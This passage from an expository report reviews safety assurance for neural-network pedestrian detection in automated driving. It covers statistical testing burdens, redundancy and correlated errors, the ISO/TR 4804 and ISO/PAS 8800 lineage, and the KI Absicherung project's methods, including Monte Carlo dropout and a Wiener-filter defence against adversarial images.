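An assessor could use the table to find what is missing from a project, but it is much less helpful for judging whether a label quality report that finds errors in 2% of the boxes is good enough. The appendix also does not arrange the artifacts into an argument, whereas Burton and colleagues had done so with GSN.

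### What the car can notice on the road

Wood and colleagues name four challenges for a network in operation and match types of monitoring to them. The examples in the middle column are invented.

| Challenge | Example | Proposed monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| The network cannot recognise that something is unknown to it | It labels a new delivery robot as a bicycle | Check inputs for new objects, behaviour and rules; keep collecting data |
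| It copies the high confidence of its training labels, even in unclear situations | It gives a blurred shape a score of 0.97 | Check inputs for new concepts; look for biases across the fleet |
| It may rely on features that have no real meaning for the task | It finds pedestrians by the pavement under them | Run the observers in the car; look for biases across the fleet |
| Its performance can change when inputs drift from the training data | It misses more people after snowfall | Check for statistical drift; keep collecting data |

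A car on the road has no labels to compare its detections with, so a missed pedestrian may go unnoticed unless another sensor or a later frame shows the person. Checks on inputs need no labels, but they only show that an image is unusual, and a detector can also fail on an ordinary one. Looking for biases across a fleet takes time, so it mainly protects people who encounter the next version of the software. That version may come with a new safety mechanism, a retrained network or a changed ODD, and the developers may have to validate the system again.

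### The networks that Appendix B leaves out

Wood and colleagues exclude end-to-end networks, which compute control commands directly from raw sensor data. They recommend a modular system with the network as one software component. This was the most common use of deep learning in automated driving in 2019, but the industry has since moved towards end-to-end networks. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) traces the shift from modular systems to learned models that link perception and control. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) predicts that large-scale consumer use across several car makers will begin in 2026, where Tesla had been the only vendor. Its examples include the Mercedes-Benz CLA with Nvidia's software. Mercedes-Benz, then named Daimler, was one of the eleven companies behind the white paper.

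These systems require the driver to stay attentive, so they fall below level 3 and outside the white paper's scope in any case. The exclusion will matter more if developers use the same design at levels 3 and 4. An end-to-end network does not have to produce a list of pedestrians, and without one engineers have nothing to compare with labelled boxes. A different architecture may close part of this gap. Nikkei Business's *E2E Autonomous Driving Summit Seminar Review* (2026) describes an Nvidia design in which a classical system and a learned one each propose a path and an arbitration layer chooses between them in real time. This resembles the doer/checker idea, and developers could still apply Appendix B to any perception network in the classical half.

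### Two billion kilometres, or two detectors

A positive risk balance is easy to state but extremely expensive to measure. Let p be the human rate on the Autobahn, one fatal crash per 661 million km. A car with exactly this rate drives N kilometres without a fatal crash with probability (1 − p)^N, which is very nearly e^(−pN). To show with 95% confidence that a car is no worse than this, its developers need a distance that a car with rate p would survive only 5% of the time:

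N = −ln(0.05) / p ≈ 3 × 661 million km ≈ 2 billion km

To show that an automated car is as safe as human drivers, a hundred cars would have to drive day and night at 100 km/h for about 23 years, or about 2 billion km, without a fatal crash. One fatal crash would raise the distance to about 3.1 billion km. Showing that the car is ten times safer than human drivers would take 20 billion km. If the software were updated partway through, the kilometres before and after the update would have been driven by different systems.

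Wood and colleagues acknowledge that road testing alone cannot provide high confidence about deaths and injuries. They propose combining it with simulation, tests of selected scenarios, separate tests of each element and monitoring after sale. For the highway pilot, they consider several million kilometres of real driving appropriate. Driving that far can reveal many faults but very little about the risk of death. A car ten times as deadly as human drivers on the Autobahn would still have about an 86% chance of completing 10 million km without a fatal crash. Most of the safety case therefore depends on the indirect methods, which the white paper only outlines.

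Redundancy could reduce the burden. If either of two detectors can trigger braking, the car misses a pedestrian only when both fail. Suppose each misses 1 in 1,000. If their errors are independent, they jointly miss 1 in a million, and engineers can support that figure by testing each detector for the far more frequent single misses. With correlated errors, the joint rate is approximately

P(both miss) ≈ ρq + q²

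where q is each detector's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors. For q = 0.001 and ρ = 0.1, the result is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times worse than under independence. The white paper does ask for "reasonable evidence of independence" when developers rely on redundancy, but doesn't specify how low the correlation must be or how to measure it.

With funding from KI Absicherung, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) investigated both questions in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*. They first estimated how many labelled images a direct test of perception would need. Their most favourable case assumed one death per 250 million km on all German roads and one image every 10 metres, which makes 25 billion images. They multiplied this by 3 for statistical confidence, by 10 because they expected people to demand much safer machines, and by 2 because they allowed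 perception only half of the acceptable risk. Labelling the resulting 1.5 trillion images at five minutes each and the German minimum wage would cost about €1.2 trillion, a third of the country's economic output in 2019.

They then calculated how far redundancy reduces this number under the same favourable assumptions:

| System | Labelled images needed |
|---|---|
| Tested directly as a whole | 1.5 trillion |
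| Two networks, independent errors | 52 million |
| Two networks, correlation 0.01 | 37 billion |
| Three networks, independent errors | 1.5 million |
| Three networks, correlations 0.01 | 5 billion |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which Gottschalk and colleagues consider rare in nature, removes most of the saving. To see what correlations real networks have, they trained pairs of small image classifiers on handwritten letters (the EMNIST dataset) and on small colour photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR10). They varied whether the two networks shared training images, architecture and the method of setting initial weights, and ran each of the eight combinations ten times.

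Networks trained on the same images had error correlations of about 0.71 for letters and 0.74 for photographs. Training them on separate images lowered these to about 0.58 and 0.65, whereas changing the architecture or initialisation made almost no difference. For letters, each network trained on separate images was wrong about 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, two such networks would both be wrong about 1% of the time, but a correlation of 0.58 implies more than 6%. The errors coincided almost completely on the images where the networks were most certain. This is worrying for any safeguard that relies on confidence, although a few wrong labels could produce the same pattern.

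Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to remove the correlation in training by penalising a network for repeating the other network's mistakes. A mild penalty lowered the correlation on letters to about 0.5 and improved the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point. A very strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. It worked better to give each of five networks a view of a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, which produced a mean correlation of about 0.24 with no special training. Even the lowest correlations in the experiments would reduce the required test data by a factor of ten at most.

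These were toy tasks, and Gottschalk and colleagues caution that the numbers do not carry over directly to cameras, lidar and radar. Sensors that work on different physical principles may well fail together less often, since darkness impairs a camera but not a radar. They can still fail together, though, as when a parked van hides a pedestrian from both camera and lidar.

The next result does not depend on the toy data. To claim the full benefit of redundancy, engineers must show that the correlation is no larger than the miss rate q of a single network. The uncertainty in a measured correlation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images, so they need roughly 3/q² images. For the two detectors above, this is about three million, as many as a direct test of the 1-in-a-million claim would need. The white paper is right to require evidence of independence, but getting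 it from test data alone would take as much testing as redundancy was meant to avoid. Engineers would need other grounds for believing the errors independent, such as an analysis of how each sensor fails.

### From white paper to ISO document

The consortium's slides record an application to ISO for a Technical Report on 4 September 2019, two months after the white paper was published. ISO published the resulting report, ISO/TR 4804, *Road vehicles — Safety and cybersecurity for automated driving systems*, in December 2020. It keeps the white paper's order of topics, its five challenges for validation and much of the wording of its introduction. Its Annex B, on building safety-related parts of the car with DNNs, has the same title as the white paper's Appendix B. These similarities and the application leave little doubt that the text came from the white paper.

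As a Technical Report, ISO/TR 4804 informs its readers and sets no requirements, so the status of the advice changed less than the ISO number might suggest. The report did expand the white paper's heading on positive risk balance to "Positive risk balance and avoidance of unreasonable risk", which shows a change of emphasis. The addition matters because a car could be safer than the average human driver overall and still pose an unreasonable risk to some people, such as wheelchair users.

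ISO withdrew ISO/TR 4804 on 29 April 2025 and replaced it with a Technical Specification published that month, ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025). According to its foreword, it is a technical revision of the report. The specification adds objectives and requirements, and lists a "quantitative risk balance" among its example solutions for deciding what risk is acceptable. Annex B remains as 17 pages of informative text under a broader title, "Safety for artificial intelligence (AI) – Application to automated driving systems". ISO marked the specification for revision in December 2025.

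This line of documents developed alongside ISO/PAS 8800 and did not lead to it. The catalogue of DIN, the German standards institute, assigns ISO/TS 5083 (2025) to working group 13, whereas working group 14 of the same subcommittee produced the PAS. Simkin (2023), in *AI and Functional Safety*, lists both as drafts in March 2023, with ISO/TS 5083 due by the end of that year and the PAS by March 2024. The two groups may have exchanged ideas or members, but the parallel timetable does not show that the PAS drew on the white paper.

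The white paper's artifacts resemble the work products that the PAS requires, which are the documented results at the end of each phase. The comparison below draws on ISO's published contents list and Hawkins's worked example.

| White paper, 2019 | Closest counterpart in ISO/PAS 8800, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Requirements specification with the ODD | Definition of the input space; AI safety requirements |
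| Dataset specification and labelled dataset | Dataset requirements, design and implementation |
| Architecture specification and extra safety mechanisms | Choice of architectural and development measures |
| Validation and test report | Verification and validation of the AI system |
| Monitoring of performance, rare cases and data shifts | Measures during operation |
| No separate artifact | Known insufficiencies and the inputs for which they occur |

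Any careful team that develops a network from data has to specify, collect, train, test and monitor, so two groups could have come up with most of these rows independently. The two documents do differ in the last row. Under Appendix B, a team that finds its detector failing on overturned lorries would mainly add pictures of them and retrain. Under the PAS, as Hawkins explains, the team must also tell the engineers responsible for the surrounding system about any part of the input space where the network does not meet its requirements. Those engineers can then add a radar check or restrict where the car may drive.

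## The KI Absicherung project

KI Absicherung (roughly "safeguarding AI") ran from July 2019 to June 2022 and aimed to make the safety of AI-based driving functions provable. Its 24 partners included the car makers Volkswagen, Audi, BMW and Opel, suppliers such as Bosch, Continental and ZF, several technology companies, and eight universities and research institutes. Volkswagen led the consortium. Fraunhofer IAIS, a research institute for data analysis and AI, was co-leader and coordinated the science. The federal economics ministry contributed €19.2 million of the €41 million budget, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving* (2022).

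The German car industry association, the VDA, initiated the project, according to *Assurance Methodology for In-vehicle AI* (Blank, Hüger and Mock, 2022). It was the first of four related AI projects under the association's programme for autonomous and connected driving. The companies that would later have to write safety cases therefore helped define what a safety case should look like. No certification body or approval authority was among the partners, although one subproject was responsible for keeping in touch with such bodies.

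### From the function to the assurance case

The project applied its method to a single use case, detecting pedestrians at urban intersections. *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023) describes the task as single-frame detection, meaning that the network processes each camera or lidar frame without using earlier ones. *Towards Safe AI for Automated Driving* (Hüger, 2021) reports that partners built five versions of the network. Intel's assigned a class to every pixel, Opel's drew two-dimensional boxes, BMW's drew three-dimensional boxes, ZF's outlined each person separately, and Heidelberg University's estimated body posture.

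*An Integrated Approach to a Safety Argumentation for AI-Based Perception Functions* (Mock, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) describes the method as risk-based. The team specified the function, the components around it (such as a plausibility check on its output) and the ODD. For the ODD they built an ontology, a structured vocabulary of the road users, weather, lighting and objects that can appear at an intersection and how each can vary. They then set safety goals. *KI Absicherung* (Gimm and Schicktanz, 2022), the final report of the German Aerospace Center (DLR) on its part in the project, gives the example that the function must detect every relevant pedestrian early enough for the car to brake or swerve.

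From the goals the team derived safety requirements, and from the lists by Willers, Sämann, Schwalbe and their colleagues it took the safety concerns that might stand in the way. Each concern needed a safety mechanism to reduce it and a metric to show whether the mechanism worked. Hüger's example of brittleness shows how the pieces connect:

1. The concern is that small changes to an image may make the detector fail.
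2. The requirement is that it keeps its performance under reasonable disturbances. Engineers work out what is reasonable from the ODD, the data and the sensor's specifications.
3. The metric is performance on disturbed images.
4. One mechanism is AugMix, a training method that blends several altered versions of an image and teaches the network to cope with the result.
5. The evidence is the measured effect of AugMix on 14 kinds of disturbance that were absent from training.

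The result then goes into a GSN assurance case to support the claim that the detector is robust. If the 14 disturbances include fog and blur but not a cracked lens, the result does not support a claim that the detector is robust to a cracked lens.

Most of the images were synthetic. A simulation records where every pedestrian stands and how much of each one is hidden, so the labels are exact and engineers can sort the detector's errors by distance, clothing or lighting. They can also stage a child running into the road without endangering anyone. One work package collected requests for images from the whole project, ranked them and sent them to the companies that generated the scenes. DLR searched the recorded paths of road users in real traffic for critical situations, then rebuilt the most critical one as a synthetic scene.

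### Evidence workstreams

The method developers who invented safety mechanisms seldom knew how to write a safety case, and safety engineers seldom knew what a mechanism did inside a network. Hüger's slides place the two groups in "AI Land" and "Safety Land". To connect them, the project set up the evidence workstream, in which each method developer worked with a "safety buddy" and a "test buddy". Together they produced a metric, a test strategy and a "mini-GSN" (a small piece of argument that could later fit into the full assurance case).

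A workstream began with a catalogue of possible mechanisms for addressing a known weakness. The developer and the safety expert chose the most promising, and the test expert designed a test of how well it worked. A data engineer checked whether there were enough suitable images for a statistically meaningful result. If the mechanism worked, the safety expert could use the test report as evidence. If it did not, the group combined it with another or went back to the catalogue.

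This arrangement makes it harder for a developer to pick a flattering metric after seeing the results. The testing was only partly independent, though, because the test expert designed the tests but the developer ran them. Anyone relying on such evidence for a car on sale would want someone else to repeat the tests.

### Monte Carlo dropout

By September 2021 the partners had worked on about 80 mechanisms. These included heat maps, which the engineering firm umlaut tried to make fast enough for monitoring in a moving car, and a fuzz-testing tool that searches for inputs on which a network fails (fortiss, *KI Absicherung*). Houben, Abrecht and colleagues surveyed the wider field for the project in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021). They found that most mechanisms target only one kind of insufficiency and concluded that a full safety argument will usually need many of them.

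Willers and colleagues had suggested Monte Carlo dropout as a remedy for unreliable confidence values. In this method, the network processes the same image several times with random parts switched off. Engineers normally use dropout only in training, to keep the network from relying too heavily on any one part. If they leave it on after training, T runs on the same image give slightly different scores p₁ to p_T. The mean score is p̄ = (1/T) Σ pₜ, and the spread is the standard deviation, √((1/T) Σ (pₜ − p̄)²).

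Suppose five runs give a shape at the kerb the scores 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.4, and give another shape 0.52, 0.49, 0.50, 0.48 and 0.51. Both have a mean of 0.5, and an ordinary network might report that score for both, but the spread is 0.26 for the first shape and about 0.01 for the second. A car that has the spread can treat the first shape as something the network has not learned to judge, and slow down or rely on its radar. During development, engineers can also use the spread to decide which images to label next. Houben and colleagues report that this kind of selection can improve image classifiers significantly, but they think its usefulness for real data collection has not been sufficiently demonstrated.

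Repeated runs add computing time. At ten runs per image, a system that handles 20 images a second would need 200 passes a second. Engineers can reduce the computation somewhat by confining the dropout to the last layers and reusing the results from the earlier ones.

Monte Carlo dropout does not guarantee that the spread grows when the network is wrong, which is what matters for a safety case. All the runs share the same weights and training images, so if the training set contained hardly any wheelchair users, all ten runs may overlook one with no spread between them. Gottschalk and colleagues had found such shared errors even in separately trained networks. To show that the spread does reveal errors, a team therefore has to measure how many of the detector's misses come with a high spread, using the kinds of pedestrian it is worried about.

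### The Wiener filter

In *From a Fourier-Domain Perspective on Adversarial Examples to a Wiener Filter Defense*, Kapoor, Bär and colleagues (2020) used a Wiener filter to defend against adversarial attacks, here meaning deliberate changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice.

The researchers first analysed the attacks with a Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of regular wave patterns, from broad to very fine. Attacks on ICNet, a fast network that assigns a class to every pixel, showed a grid of strong frequencies. This grid was almost the same for all 2,975 training images and for four quite different kinds of attack. Attacks on a second network, FCN, showed a box-shaped pattern instead. The pattern thus depends mainly on the network's architecture, particularly on the layers that enlarge or shrink the image.

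A defender who knows the pattern can suppress it. If |X|² is the strength of the clean image at some frequency and |R|² that of the attack, the filter multiplies that frequency by

G = |X|² / (|X|² + |R|²)

Where the image is nine times as strong as the attack, G is 0.9 and the frequency passes almost unchanged. Where the attack is three times as strong as the image, G is 0.25. Kapoor and colleagues averaged these factors over many images and attacks to obtain one fixed filter. They applied it to every incoming image before passing the image to the network, so the car does not have to detect that it is under attack.

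They tested the filter on 500 street images from Cityscapes, a public dataset recorded in German cities, and scored the networks by intersection over union, averaged over all classes.

| | ICNet | FCN |
|---|---|---|
| Score on clean images, no filter | 67.3% | 48.5% |
| Change on clean images with the filter | about −0.5 points | about −0.5 points |
| Average gain under attack | about +6 points | about +3 points |
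| Gain with a filter built from only one kind of attack | +8 points | +3.4 points |

The last row is the most encouraging because real attackers will not use the methods the defender prepared for. The filter also did better than the five other image-cleaning methods in most settings, and it beat all five when the attacker took the defence into account.

The experiment has several gaps as safety evidence. A gain of six points does not show how far the attacked network remains below its score of 67.3% on clean images. The average covers all classes, including road and sky, so it does not show how many more pedestrians the network detected with the filter. The attacks were digital changes to stored images, not physical changes such as stickers on a road sign. Because the pattern depends on the architecture, a team that changes the network has to compute and test the filter again.

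The filter slightly lowers accuracy on every ordinary image and raises it only on attacked ones. For ICNet, it would improve average accuracy only if more than about one image in 13 were attacked. A company could still reasonably choose the filter, because a successful attack may do far more harm than a slightly blurred outline, but it would have to make that argument in the safety case.

### What the results support

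Schwalbe lists conditions that a method must meet before its results count as evidence. The method must measure what the claim requires, be known to work and be applied correctly. A performance claim also needs a suitable metric, enough data for statistical significance, representative test images and valid assumptions about the rest of the car. The Wiener filter experiment meets some of these conditions for the claim that the filter reduces the effect of digital attacks on two particular networks. However, its metric is unsuitable and its attacks are unrepresentative for the broader claim that a pedestrian detector is safe from attackers.

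Project members, Simon Burton among them, sorted evidence into four categories that are meant to compensate for one another's weaknesses:

| Evidence | Example for the pedestrian detector | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Measured failure rate | Share of pedestrians missed in a test set | The test is too small to cover the streets |
| Tests for specific weaknesses | Performance in rain, noise and blur | Nobody tested the disturbances left off the list |
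| Measures during development | Checks on data coverage; tools for finding weak spots | Their effect on the failure rate is often impossible to measure |
| Measures in operation | A monitor that flags images unlike the training data | A detector can fail on ordinary images too |

One of the development tools plotted the height of each pedestrian in pixels against how well the network had detected that person. The network generally detected taller figures better, but it did badly on some large ones. When the analysts opened those images, they found that several showed people on bicycles, which an average miss rate would have hidden. The finding was only a hypothesis, and the team would have needed a separate test on cyclists to turn it into evidence.

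Another technique checks for contradictions within the network. Schwalbe describes a small additional model that reads the network's intermediate layers and marks where they represent a head. Engineers then check whether every pixel belonging to a head also belongs to a person. If the layers represent a head where the network detects no person, something has gone wrong, and engineers can find this out without labelled images. The check can't catch a missed pedestrian whose head is hidden behind a van, or one whom the network does not represent at all.

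The project concluded that engineers can build a convincing assurance case for such a detector if the design of the surrounding system openly allows for the network's weaknesses and they can determine the remaining failure rate with enough confidence. It was still unclear how much remaining risk society and the law would accept, and the thresholds that Willers and colleagues had asked for depend on that.

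### Limits, and the successor project

Gimm and Schicktanz state that the work package on the safety argument did not aim at a complete safety proof for an actual pedestrian detector. It assumed that an AI function is hard to defend as safe on its own. The project therefore produced a worked-out method and parts of an example, and no vehicle has received approval on that basis. Gimm and Schicktanz describe the test strategy and test plan as a possible starting point for releasing a product.

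*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system, but the system runs only in a simulator and within a deliberately minimal ODD. KI Absicherung worked on a realistic intersection, and its safety argument remained incomplete. Together the two efforts give a fair idea of the state of the art in 2022, when a team could complete a safety argument only for a very simple simulated setting.

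The use of synthetic data is probably the project's most serious limitation. A network can learn the look of rendered skin and asphalt and then do worse on camera images. Houben and colleagues call the step from synthetic to real data one of the core challenges in the field. To examine this problem, the project set up a work package to compare datasets of different quality, and it created its own dataset partly to find out whether synthetic images can replace real ones. A miss rate measured only in simulation doesn't establish how a network will perform on the road unless someone has shown that the errors match.

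Testing on single frames is a limit because it cannot distinguish an isolated miss from the runs of misses on which Salay and colleagues based their crash estimate. However, Gimm and Schicktanz also list project work on image sequences and on tracking pedestrians in three dimensions. The project covered only one object class, but the partners intended the method to apply beyond pedestrians, and Hüger suggested it as a template for the industry. That is plausible for the procedure, which does not mention pedestrians, but the evidence would have to be collected again for every class.

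A successor project, Safe AI Engineering, began in March 2025 and is due to run until February 2028. It has 24 partners and a budget of €34.5 million, according to Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering*. The partners now include TÜV AI.Lab, from the certification field, and the federal highway research institute, which gives the project closer access to the people who would judge a safety case. The project uses both real and synthetic data and covers the whole life of an AI function, including monitoring after deployment. DLR's *Trustworthy autonomy* describes three use cases that progress from static scenes to complex moving traffic.

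These plans address the limits on data and time, but the example is still pedestrian detection, so the question of other object classes remains open. By late 2026 the project was a little over halfway through, and its partners' descriptions gave aims and methods but no measured results. It is too early to say whether the gap between simulation and real streets has narrowed.

### The route to ISO working group 14

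The project aimed to influence standards from the start. One work package was to identify the relevant committees, follow their work and coordinate contact with them. Hüger's talk of 16 September 2021 listed an ISO proposal on "Road Vehicles: Safety & AI" as work in progress, six days after ISO had registered the project that became ISO/PAS 8800. ISO (2021) presented the new group's activities to the UN working party on automated vehicles the same month. The research project and the committee therefore worked in parallel for about nine months.

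Fraunhofer IAIS, one of the project's leaders, announced in June 2022 that the results would "be introduced into the ASAM and ISO/PAS 8800 standardization committees" (ASAM is an association that develops technical standards for car development). The announcement shows that the partners planned to bring their work to the ISO/PAS 8800 committee, but not that they did so or that the committee accepted any of it.

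The strongest documented link between the project and ISO/PAS 8800 is Simon Burton. He had published the early GSN arguments at Bosch before moving to Fraunhofer IKS, a project partner that worked on the assurance strategy. He co-wrote an article on the project's method with Blank and colleagues, and Hüger credits him with work on the evidence workstreams. In the University of York's *Spotlight profile* (2024), Burton describes himself as convenor of an ISO working group on safety and AI for road vehicles and as project lead for ISO/PAS 8800.

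The person who led the writing of the PAS had helped to develop KI Absicherung's method and, before that, one of the main academic approaches, so he very likely brought ideas from both into the group. Abrecht and colleagues' statement that the safety concerns inspired the PAS also suggests that earlier work influenced it. Other partner companies likely had delegates in the group too, because ISO committees draw heavily on industry, but ISO does not publish the membership of its working groups.

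The announcement, Burton's profile and the project's articles do not link any clause of the PAS to KI Absicherung. A citation in the PAS or a committee record would settle what the group adopted. The assurance argument at the centre of the PAS could have come from the project, from Burton's earlier papers, from ISO 26262's safety case or from several members who had reached the same view. The PAS's influence on research is easier to document, since Fraunhofer IKS lists ISO/PAS 8800 among the standards that Safe AI Engineering builds into its method.
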